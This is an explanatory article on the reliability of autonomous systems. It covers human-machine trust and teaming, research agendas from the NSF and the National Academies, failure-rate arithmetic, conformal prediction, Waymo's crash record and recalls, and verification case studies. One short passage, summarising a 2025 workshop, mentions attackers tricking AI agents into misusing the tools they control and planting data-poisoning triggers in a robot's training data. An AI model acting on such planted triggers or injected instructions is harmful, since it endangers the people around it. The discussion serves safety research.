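Trust should reflect a system's reliability in the current conditions as well as its average reliability, because a system may work well in sunshine and badly in snow. Trust also changes with experience. According to the U.S. Air Force, people lose it quickly after a failure and regain it slowly. A driver who has seen a car handle the same junction 70 times may trust it there, but has learned little about what it would do if someone crossed the road between junctions.

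The machine can help by indicating when people should rely on it. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses "assurance" differently from safety engineers, to mean any property or behaviour of a machine that raises or lowers a user's trust. In Israelsen's main example, an unmanned vehicle tries to leave a road network while another vehicle pursues it. The unmanned vehicle could show its operator how likely its plan is to succeed. If the chance is low, a good display reduces the operator's trust, and the operator can then suggest another route, so a display that always raised trust would be dangerous.

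Zacharias and colleagues recommended four ways to support appropriate trust. The machine should approach problems somewhat as a person would, or at least make its reasoning traceable. It should also monitor its own condition and surroundings, and communicate in ways natural for people. People and machines should train together, so that each can learn how the other behaves when something goes wrong.

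### Transparency in both directions

Topcu and colleagues' 2020 report on the CCC workshops listed "bidirectional transparency" among the unsolved problems. This requires that a person understand the machine's goals and limits, and that the machine detect what the person intends and whether they are paying attention. For instance, a pilot may decide to abort a landing while the autopilot is still carrying it out.

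The test car in Tempe lacked the second kind of transparency. A camera inside it recorded the operator's glances, but the camera was part of a separate monitoring device, and the driving system did not use its recordings. A driving system that responded to the operator's glances could sound an alarm after a few seconds of inattention, then slow down and stop the car if the operator ignored it. Such a system can still miss inattention, since an operator may look at the road while thinking about something else.

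Experiments on the first kind, from machine to person, have had mixed results. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues asked 30 people to direct several unmanned vehicles with the help of a program that recommended plans. The simplest of three displays gave basic information about the plan, the second added the program's reasoning, and the third also included its predictions and uncertainty. People judged the recommendations more accurately as the display gave them more information, and they took no longer to respond.

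*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), a much larger experiment, found a disadvantage to showing people a model's formula. In it, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a mathematical model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and its formula was either visible or hidden. People who saw the formula for the two-fact model were better at predicting its estimates. But people who saw either formula were worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, apparently because they had too much information to notice the oddity.

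The results may differ because the displays gave people different information. Mercado and colleagues' fullest display described the likely results of a plan, which the operator had to judge anyway. The apartment formula showed how the model calculated a price, but not whether the model could price that apartment well. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess, but they do show that designers need to test a display on cases in which the machine is wrong.

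### Whether a team beats its better member

Topcu and colleagues also set a standard for success: the best human-machine team should outperform both the best person and the best machine. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a consensus study for the Air Force, examined what this would take. Its committee thought teams would fall short of the standard unless people could do four things:

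- understand and predict the machine's behaviour
- trust it to an appropriate degree
- make accurate decisions using its output
- control it in time

The committee set out 57 research objectives on subjects such as measuring trust over time, training people and machines together, and using AI to coordinate a team. It sorted them into work for the next 1 to 5 years, 6 to 10 years and beyond, but the National Academies wrote that they could not be fully ranked because all were important. The list is thorough, but it gives a funder who can pay for only ten objectives little help in choosing them.

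A simple calculation shows why good decisions from the machine's output are hard to achieve. Suppose a person and a machine each answer a yes-or-no question. The person is right 80% of the time and the machine 90%, and their errors are independent:

| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---:|
| Both are right | 72% |
| Only the machine is right | 18% |
| Only the person is right | 8% |
| Both are wrong | 2% |

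If the person always knew which answer to trust, the team would be right 98% of the time. If the person always followed the machine, the team would be right 90% of the time, the same as the machine alone. If the person chose at random whenever the two disagreed, the team would be right 72 + 9 + 4 = 85% of the time, which is worse than the machine alone.

To do better than the machine alone, the person must reject its wrong answers much more reliably than its right ones. If the person catches half of the machine's errors on the 8% of questions where only the person is right, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. Wrongly overruling the machine on about 22% of the questions where only it is right, which make up 18% of the total, would cancel that gain. An explanation that merely makes the machine more persuasive reduces both kinds of rejection, so it may bring no overall benefit.

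Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The average shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Two of the experiments show the range:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
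|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Identifying fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Combining people with AI tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen it when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to accept advice. Most of the experiments involved advice on a screen, so they are only indirect evidence about robots and vehicles, but they contradict the assumption that keeping a person involved always improves decisions. In *Human-AI Teaming*, a review of the National Academies' study, Quandt argues that researchers need a mathematical model of human-machine teams, because good individual performance doesn't guarantee good team performance.

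### The dispute over the word "team"

The National Academies defended the team model because it draws designers' attention to communication and coordination, which they neglect when they consider only the machine. The committee added that people should generally have authority over the AI, for ethical and practical reasons. Zacharias and colleagues went further and wanted an autonomous system to be able to act as a subordinate, a peer or a supervisor, and to change roles as needed. It is hard to see how a machine could supervise people who have authority over it, unless someone specifies which of its instructions those people may refuse.

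Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the teammate model. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that designers do better to build powerful tools that people control, because computers are not people and cannot take responsibility as people do. A surgeon, for example, operates a surgical robot and remains responsible for the operation. Klein and colleagues had already doubted in 2004 that a machine could fully enter into the agreement that holds a human team together.

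Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, had identified failures by both Uber and the operator.

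Topcu and colleagues asked who is responsible when no one can tell whether the person, the machine or both were at fault. Calling people and machines a team doesn't settle this, and Shneiderman is right that it can make the question easier to avoid. But calling the machine a tool would not have helped Uber's operator, who already had full authority to override it. She lacked an early warning and a task that would keep her attention on the road. Designers can use the research on coordination and still state in advance who may give orders, who must respond and who is accountable for each decision.

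### Turning teamwork into requirements

Phrases such as "keep the operator informed" are too vague for an engineer to test. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, collected more precise statements from standards, technical reports and research papers. They started with 72 documents, kept 14 and extracted 361 requirements, which they sorted into six categories and 21 subcategories. The table-leg robot might have these requirements in each category:

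| Category | Possible requirement for the table-leg robot |
|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | A lamp shows whether the robot has registered the worker's grip |
| Control and coordination | The worker can set how long the robot waits |
| Communication and decision support | If an attempt fails, the robot indicates which condition was missing |
| Safety and risk mitigation | The robot keeps its grip if a sensor fails |
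| Team performance monitoring | The robot detects that the worker is tired and slows down |
| Team capabilities and authority | The worker can stop the robot at any time |

The researchers then tested the categories on 448 requirements from 19 other sources and classified 412 of them (92%). Five specialists also evaluated the taxonomy. An engineer can use it as a checklist, for example to notice when a specification covers the robot's performance but not the worker's. Mavridou and colleagues found no case studies with ethical requirements, so the checklist has a gap in ethics, where the dispute about responsibility is most difficult. The study also does not show that teams work better when they meet more of the requirements.

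### Finding failures before anything is built

A checklist helps engineers find missing requirements, but they also need to work out how an interaction could fail. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose doing this during design, when changes are still cheap. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side. Each repeatedly observes, interprets, decides and acts.
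2. Mark every point at which information or a command passes between them.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each point.
4. Rewrite each failure in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace its causes backwards through the diagram and its effects forwards.

The list in step 3 comes from sets of questions that the researchers call lenses. One covers whether the machine's output is accurate, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether it changes when the input hardly does, and whether it reports its uncertainty. Another covers whether the person uses the output as intended, relies on it when they shouldn't, deliberately abuses it or ignores it.

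Their example is an imaginary program that helps air traffic controllers decide the order of landings. When an aircraft requests an unplanned landing, the program recommends a new sequence. The analysis identifies two possible failures: the recommendation may keep changing, or the controller may not understand it in time. Tracing the second failure forwards leads to two risks: a busy controller may accept the sequence without understanding it, or may learn to ignore the program even when it is right. Tracing it backwards leads to possible causes, such as unusual data or a program that reacts too strongly to small changes. Engineers could then make the program more stable, warn controllers when conditions are unusual and watch for controllers who accept or reject nearly everything.

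The same questions apply to the car in Tempe. An engineer who asked whether its output was stable might have found that the software discarded an object's history each time it reclassified the object. One who traced the emergency procedure forwards would have found a one-second wait in which the operator had to act without an alert. Such faults are easier to find after an accident, and Larwood and colleagues did not test whether their method helps engineers find more of them beforehand. A fair test would give two groups of engineers the same unfinished design, have only one group use the method, and compare the hazards each group found with those that later appeared in trials.

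## 2023 to 2025: holding learned components to the standards of safety engineering

Methods such as Larwood and colleagues' help engineers list what could go wrong, but safety engineers also want to know how often each failure will happen and how much harm it will do. The National Academies use commercial jets to show what this discipline can achieve. At the 2022 accident rate, someone who flew every day would travel for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Between 2023 and 2025, the NSF and the National Academies asked how machines with learning-enabled components could meet similarly strict standards.

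### The NSF's $20 million programme

The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals, offered $20 million over two years for about nine projects a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, were partners in the programme. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for it, a quarter of the total, and also funded the National Academies' study.

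Applicants had to state in plain English what safety would mean for the whole system, list their assumptions about its surroundings and explain how they would measure safety. The larger projects had to include experiments on a real system. The NSF excluded research on defending systems against attackers and work that would improve safety only as a side effect of better accuracy. These terms put far more weight on safety than the agency's 2016 call for proposals on smart and autonomous systems did.

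The NSF conceded that it might be impossible to verify a learned component for every input. It suggested testing systems on data generated systematically from realistic but pessimistic conditions. Michael Littman, who headed one of the NSF divisions involved, told Federal News Network that the challenge was to build software that stays safe as it adapts to new data.

NSF announced 11 projects in the first round, worth $10.9 million. Researchers in Illinois and South Carolina proposed a version of the Simplex architecture that learns to deal with unknown obstacles. A Princeton team planned a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when necessary. A team in Virginia planned to search for rare traffic situations in which driving software fails, then repair the software. Two of the projects dealt with generative AI, such as ChatGPT.

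The last deadline for the NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme was in January 2024, and the NSF has since archived the programme. Its page doesn't mention a replacement, although other programmes may still fund similar work.

### A workshop with a broad idea of safety

At the February 2025 workshop in Pennsylvania, grant-holders from the programme and specialists in machine-learning theory and language models split into four groups to discuss defining safety, designing for it, analysing it, and attacks and defences. The programme had ruled out research on attacks two years earlier.

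*Science of Safe AI*, the workshop's report, describes three kinds of safety. The first concerns the system's state, for example that a drone never hits the ceiling. The second concerns adversaries, who might alter what the system perceives. The third concerns people, who need to understand what the system will do and where its limits are. The participants agreed that harm depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but could injure a frail person at home. They also noted that a fleet of cars making the same unsafe choice does more harm than one bad driver.

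The group on attacks worried about AI models that can act as well as answer questions. An attacker might trick an AI agent into misusing the software it controls, or tamper with a robot's training data so that a special signal makes it do something harmful. The group thought researchers had neglected this kind of tampering. It also considered how one rogue agent could disrupt the rest when agents negotiate with one another, for example to schedule meetings for their users.

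According to the workshop's report, AI companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, and this makes safety a good subject for publicly funded research. Only two of the roughly 80 people listed in the report worked for companies, so this argument came mostly from people who might receive the funding. It is also less convincing for driverless taxis than for chatbots, because taxi operators can lose customers and permits after one serious crash.

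### The National Academies' ten research gaps

In their narrower October 2025 report, the National Academies considered only physical harm to people, property or the environment from systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids. They left out chatbots, privacy and fairness. The report describes knowledge as of the end of 2024, and some of it is already out of date, including the account of what neural network verification can handle.

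The narrower scope makes safety easier to measure. The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when its risk is below the level society accepts in that context. No comparable measure exists for much of what the workshop discussed. But the two agendas overlap. If a language model controls a robot, an attack that would make a chatbot write something offensive could make the robot hurt someone.

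The committee blamed much of the difficulty on a difference in working methods. Safety engineers write a specification for each component, while the only specification of a learned component is its training examples. Machine-learning researchers also tend to measure a component's accuracy on its own, without the machine around it. The National Academies listed ten gaps in research, shown here with examples for the warehouse robot:

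| Research gap | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| 1. Tools for specifying and collecting data | Decide how many images of crouching people and dim aisles the network needs |
| 2. Public data sets for safety problems | Sort test images into scenarios and state how much harm an error could do in each |
| 3. Learning methods for changing conditions | Keep the risk low when a quiet warehouse becomes busy |
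| 4. Protection against misleading patterns | Prevent the network from recognising people only by their reflective vests |
| 5. Explanations on a large scale | Find out why the network missed thousands of people without studying each case by hand |
| 6. Ways to express uncertainty about complex predictions | Describe the different paths a person might take |
| 7. Ways to calibrate that uncertainty | Make sure that events predicted with 90% probability happen 90% of the time |
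| 8. Verification of larger networks | Prove properties of the network that the robot actually uses |
| 9. Tests of whole systems throughout their life | Check that the robot still copes with surprises after a software update |
| 10. Measures for particular tasks | Count the people missed within stopping distance, instead of overall accuracy |

The committee did not rank the gaps, but it described the ninth as largely unaddressed because researchers mostly evaluate models during development and seldom study how a complete machine performs in use.

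### Comparing 97% with one in a billion

To show the gap between machine learning and safety engineering, the National Academies write that the best image classifier labels 97.0% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, while safety-critical systems commonly need an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

The 97.0% is almost certainly a *top-5* score, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The National Academies cite a 2019 paper by Tan and Le on the EfficientNet networks. The largest got about 84% of the images right with one guess and about 97% with five. A robot that had to rely on the first guess would be wrong about 16% of the time instead of 3%. But many errors on ImageNet, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would do no harm on a road.

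The two figures also measure different things. The 3% is a share of images. The National Academies give no unit for 10⁻⁹, but in aviation it usually means catastrophic failures per flight hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 in an hour, so a network that mislabels 3% of them makes about 1,080 errors an hour. Most of these are harmless, because another image arrives a tenth of a second later. An accident requires the network to miss a person for so long that the robot can no longer stop, and the other safeguards to fail too:

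failures per hour = people met per hour × chance of missing one for too long × chance that the other safeguards fail

Suppose the robot meets 20 people an hour, and the other safeguards fail in one case out of 1,000. To reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the network can miss at most one person in 20 million for too long. Nobody can calculate the chance of such a long miss from the accuracy per image, because a network that misses someone crouching behind a box in one image will probably miss them in the next nine too.

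The National Academies' conclusion holds despite these objections. No image classifier by itself comes close to a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so engineers have to build systems that are more reliable than their parts.

### Six detectors in the fog

Engineers can add more detectors. Suppose a robot has six, each of which misses 3% of the people it meets, and brakes if any of them detects someone. If their errors are independent, the chance that all six miss the same person is

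0.03⁶ ≈ 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is just below one in a billion. Five detectors would not be enough, since 0.03⁵ is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸.

Suppose the robot works outdoors and 1% of its encounters happen in fog, when each detector misses half the people. If each misses about 2.5% in clear air, its overall miss rate is still 3%. But in fog, the chance that all six miss the same person is 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64. The overall chance is therefore about 1 in 6,400, more than 200,000 times the first estimate.

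The robot would need 24 such detectors to get back below one in a billion, and their errors within the fog would still have to be independent. A different kind of sensor helps more. Replacing one of the six with a radar that misses 3% of people in any weather reduces the chance of missing a person to about 1 in 107,000, while adding a seventh detector of the same kind only halves it, to 1 in 12,800. Extra detectors also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly reports a person 1% of the time, independently of the others, a robot with six will brake when nobody is there almost 6% of the time.

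### Conformal prediction

The National Academies also suggest that a component could report its uncertainty in each case, so that the machine can be more careful when uncertainty is high. Most classifiers already attach a probability to each label, but these probabilities may not match how often the labels are right. *Conformal prediction* uses these probabilities to produce a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability.

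Suppose the engineers accept an error rate of 10% and have 99 labelled images that they did not use for training. They proceed as follows:

1. For each image, they subtract the probability that the network gave to the correct label from 1. The result is the image's score, which is high when the network did badly.
2. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For each new image, the robot keeps every label with a score of 0.7 or less, which means every label that the network considers at least 30% likely.

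If the network gives a new image 45% for "person", 35% for "coat rack" and 20% for "pillar", the set contains "person" and "coat rack". The robot should brake because one of the possible answers is a person.

The method works because, if the new image comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to be in any position among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. With *n* images and an error rate α, the engineers take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

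This guarantee doesn't require an accurate network. A poor network produces longer sets, which may make the robot brake unnecessarily for objects such as coat racks. But the guarantee is only an average. If 10% of the people are crouching, the sets could be right 95% of the time for standing people and only 45% of the time for crouching people, and the average would still be 90%. A sample of 99 images can also be unrepresentative by chance, so the true figure may be a few percentage points higher or lower.

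Distribution shift breaks the symmetry. In dim light, the network might give the correct label a probability below 30% in four images out of ten. The sets would then be wrong 40% of the time, and the engineers could not tell this from the calculation. The National Academies give the example of a drone trained by reinforcement learning that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second but lost easily to human pilots after a slight change to the track.

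Engineers can recalibrate a system during use if the correct answer soon becomes known. For example, a car that predicts where a cyclist will be in three seconds can check its prediction three seconds later. The car must still operate safely when its first few predictions are wrong.

Predicting a path also requires more than a set of labels. The National Academies describe a common solution, which is to fit a multidimensional bell curve around the predicted values, but warn that it often fits badly. For example, a pedestrian at a kerb will either wait or cross, but a single bell curve might be centred halfway between the two, where the pedestrian is unlikely to be.

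Very low error rates need very large samples. With 99 images, the lowest error rate the method can usefully offer is 1%, which requires using the highest of the 99 scores. An error rate of 0.1% would require a hundredth score, which doesn't exist, so the engineers would have to include every label in every set. Such a set is always correct but gives the robot no information. An error rate of 10⁻⁹ needs 999,999,999 images, which would take almost 32 years to label at one per second without a break.

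### How much driving supports a claim

Tests of a complete machine run into a similar limit. If a robot fails with probability *p* in each hour, the chance that it completes *n* hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ for small *p*. If the robot has not failed in *n* hours, engineers can reject any value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Because e⁻³ is about 0.05, they can claim with 95% confidence that

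p ≤ 3/n

After 3,000 hours without a failure, they can claim a rate of at most one failure per 1,000 hours. To claim one per billion hours, they would need 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340 years for a thousand robots working day and night. A single failure would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The formula also holds only if *p* stays the same, and any software update could change it.

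Driverless taxis have now covered enough distance to apply this reasoning to real data. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five urban areas. It estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over the same distance in those areas. Its cars had about 3, including any that were not their fault, which is 95% fewer. Allowing for chance, the expected number for its cars could plausibly be as high as 8, which would still be 86% fewer than the human figure.

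In three of the five areas, Waymo's cars had no such crashes, so the formula applies directly:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Human drivers' serious crashes per million miles | Highest rate consistent with Waymo's zero (3/n) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Waymo lists each of these as a 100% reduction, but the strength of the evidence varies greatly by city. It is strong in Los Angeles and only just sufficient in Austin. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash.

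Fatal crashes are so rare that even this much driving cannot show whether the cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive 300 million miles without one to show that its cars do no worse. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes. It cites instead a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

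At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, these figures amount to about 4 serious crashes per million hours for human drivers and about 0.2 for Waymo. Waymo's rate is still roughly 200 times higher than one per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), although it includes crashes that other people caused. Society evidently tolerates far more risk on roads than in airliners, so a driverless car can be a large improvement without meeting aviation's standard.

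### Outside checks on Waymo's figures

Waymo's researchers published their method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data, but the company still chose the comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a separate analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police.

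This result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo vehicles (Carrier Management, 2026). That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. The researchers had to judge which crashes to count, because driverless-car companies must report even minor contact that a human driver would often ignore. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles, they considered only 22% serious enough for a police report. Even if they had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its rate would still be 37% below the human rate.

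The results varied between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that IIHS found 76% fewer crashes than human drivers had in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer crashes with injuries. Both figures could be right, because IIHS's includes minor collisions and covers an earlier period, from 2021 to 2024. For injury crashes across all four cities, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's 82%.

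IIHS relied on crash reports from the companies, and its chief research officer praises Waymo's openness on Waymo's data page, so the institute is not a complete outsider. But it was careful about its conclusions. Its president called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and the institute criticised the federal system for monitoring them. The researchers could obtain mileage only for Waymo, so they could not calculate crash rates for its rivals.

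One of Waymo's assumptions is easy to test. It raises the human injury figures because an estimated 32% of such crashes never reach the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%, so the correction doesn't explain the result. Other limits are harder to remove:

- Roads: the comparison leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on roads that Waymo has already mapped.
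- Weather: none of the five areas gets much snow.
- Drivers: the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo says that it lacks the mileage data to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers or of professional taxi drivers.

Taxi drivers would be the more relevant comparison for a city deciding whether to admit driverless taxis. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Study Shows Robo Taxis Are More Dangerous In NYC* (2026) reports that a study by Hunter College and the organisation Open Plans found Waymo's vehicles more dangerous than New York's cabs. New York is not among the five areas in Waymo's data, so the company has probably driven few miles there. A crash rate based on so little driving is very uncertain, so this one is weak evidence against the much larger record elsewhere.

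### School buses and closed lanes

Crash rates can miss a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

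In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 cars, whose software it had already updated by mid-November. But most of the incidents known to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, happened after the update, so on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, covering 2,895 cars. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these violations would not appear in any of the crash rates above.

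NHTSA had also opened an investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two further recalls, each covering all 4,488 of the company's vehicles. Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

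These faults affect the whole fleet because the cars share the same software, the danger that participants at the 2025 workshop had described. A human driver who misreads an officer's signal makes one mistake, but Waymo's cars could all misread it in the same way. Shared software also lets the company correct every car at once. The National Academies recommended that an independent body analyse the causes of incidents, including near misses, and that developers be required to fix them. NHTSA's inquiry also checks whether a fix worked. Because each correction changes the software, the 271 million miles driven up to June 2026 are only indirect evidence about the current version.

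## 2024 to 2026: combining methods, and proofs written by AI

A driving record becomes weaker evidence of safety each time the software changes, and a proof applies only to the model of the system it was based on. Engineers therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence about the same machine. Farrell and colleagues list combining evidence as one of the main unsolved problems in their roadmap, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, which followed their June 2024 workshop.

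### Two communities and eleven case studies

The organisers came from two workshop series with overlapping subjects, one called Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems and the other Agents and Robots for Reliable Engineered Autonomy. According to Farrell and colleagues, the formal-methods group often lacks detailed examples of industrial size, and the robotics group tends not to know what current proof methods can do. They discussed these eleven case studies together:

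| Case study | Task | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Space debris | A robotic arm catches debris in orbit | A reliable step from simulation to hardware |
| Mine inspection | A drone retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal | Evidence from harsh conditions underground |
| Hospital triage | A rule-based system suggests diagnoses, and a clinician decides | Trials with real patients |
| Robotics competition | Robots assemble parts near a person in a simulated warehouse | Transfer to real factories |
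| Underwater vehicle | It follows a pipe or cable | Ways to handle uncertain surroundings |
| Driving | A car reasons about traffic conflicts, including moral ones | A link from abstract models to real cars |
| Home assistant | A robot follows rules that its users can add to | Ways to handle changing homes and varied users |
| Handover | BERT 2 passes a table leg to a worker | Extension to larger tasks |
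| Firefighting drone | It finds a fire on a building's wall and sprays it | Reliable perception and official approval |
| Nuclear inspection | A small robot photographs radioactive areas | Evidence strong enough for the nuclear sector |
| French Army challenge | Soldiers in a vehicle advance with the help of robots | A decision on what the robots may do alone |

One group of participants scored the cases from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, such as risk and how quickly a person would have to take over. They suggested scoring verification methods in the same way, then choosing a method whose strengths match the system's difficulties. The group acknowledges that the scores are subjective, and it did not score any methods, so the idea is untested.

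For the coming years, the roadmap focuses particularly on verifying camera-based perception. A car might mistake a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. Some errors are also more dangerous than others. Mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign causes a short delay, but mistaking it for a 30 mph sign could cause a crash. Other challenges include surroundings that no model fully captures, parts built in different ways, and standards that don't suit machines that keep changing after approval.

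### An adaptation loop and an agent with goals

The roadmap also describes two ways to organise an autonomous system's software. The first, MAPE-K, dates from a 2003 proposal for computers that manage themselves. Its letters stand for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. The warehouse robot's braking check fits this loop:

1. Monitor: the robot measures how quickly it slows down each time it brakes.
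2. Analyse: it compares the result with the 2 m/s² that its safety proof assumes.
3. Plan: if its braking is weaker, it calculates a lower speed limit.
4. Execute: it applies the new limit.

All four steps share the knowledge, which here includes the braking assumption, the map and earlier measurements.

The second is the *belief-desire-intention* agent. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true, such as "the floor in aisle 4 is wet". Its desires are its goals, such as delivering a box by noon and keeping its battery charged. Its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. Programmers usually write its possible plans as rules with an event, a condition and an action. For example, when an aisle on the route becomes wet, and a dry route would still be fast enough, the agent takes the dry route.

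MAPE-K is good at keeping a machine within safe limits, and the agent is good at choosing between goals. One way to combine them is to have the agent carry out the loop's analysis and planning steps. The monitoring step then supplies the agent's beliefs, and the execution step carries out the agent's plan. The robot would take another aisle instead of crawling along the wet one, and would record the belief, goal and rule that led to the detour. An engineer could read this record after an accident. Farrell and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated this arrangement in an underwater pipeline inspection example.

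They expect the combination to be safer and easier to explain, but give no measurements of either. An explanation is also reliable only if the robot's beliefs are correct. If its sensors miss the spill, its record will give a clear and logical explanation for a speed that is too fast for the wet floor.

### Three methods and one handover

In the handover study, published in a journal in 2020, Webster and colleagues combined model checking with simulation and physical trials to find out what share of BERT 2's handovers would succeed.

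The three methods gave different results at first. The model checker calculated a success rate of 99.9995%. In the model, the worker always behaved correctly and the robot could keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds, so it would fail only after an extremely unlikely series of sensor errors. In a simulator that ran the robot's real control code, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, mainly because the robot sometimes dropped the leg before the worker had taken it, which the formal model did not include.

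The researchers then had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times, and it lost its grip three times. Next, ten volunteers attempted ten handovers each, of which 88 succeeded. From the recordings, the researchers traced the twelve failures to three causes:

- The robot lost its grip twice.
- The pressure sensor missed a gentle pull seven times.
- The motion-tracking system lost the leg three times.

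They used these results to correct the simulator, giving its objects more realistic physical properties, letting the simulated worker pull more gently and adding tracking errors. In 500 new runs, 87.8% of handovers succeeded. One run also exposed a new fault, in which the control code crashed while waiting for the software that plans the robot's movements. The fault may never occur on the real robot, but 100 trials were too few to rule it out.

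Correcting the formal model was harder. When the researchers entered the measured sensor errors, the result stayed close to 100%, because the model treated every reading as a fresh chance of success. The measured rates applied to whole handovers. A worker who pulls too gently for the sensor may well keep doing so, and more readings won't help. The researchers therefore let each sensor decide only once per handover, and added the dropped legs and the software crash:

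(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.880

The robot kept its grip in 98 trials. All three methods now gave about 88%, which is above the researchers' 60% laboratory target but below the 95% a factory would need.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted both the simulator and the model to fit the same 100 trials. Two of the ten volunteers also accounted for seven of the twelve failures, so ten other people might produce a noticeably different failure rate. A stronger test would be to predict the results for new volunteers before they try the robot. The study's more useful findings are the faults and wrong assumptions that one method exposed in another.

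It also shows how a requirement can escape all three methods:

| Requirement | Final formal model | Simulation | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the worker is not ready, the robot keeps the leg | Proved | Met in all 53 runs that tested it | Never tested |
| The robot starts at restricted speed | Not included | Broken in 63 of 500 runs | Broken in 20 of 98 trials |
| The robot's hand moves slowly within 10 cm of a person | Not included | Never tested | Met in all 90 trials that tested it |

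None of the three methods found a violation of the first requirement, which is the most important for safety, but they did not test what happens when the robot wrongly concludes that a distracted worker is ready. The trials could not test the requirement because every volunteer was always ready. The check in the simulator counted the worker as ready whenever the sensors reported it, so it could not detect a sensor error. In the final formal model, the worker always behaved correctly and the sensors never reported readiness by mistake, so almost nothing could break the requirement.

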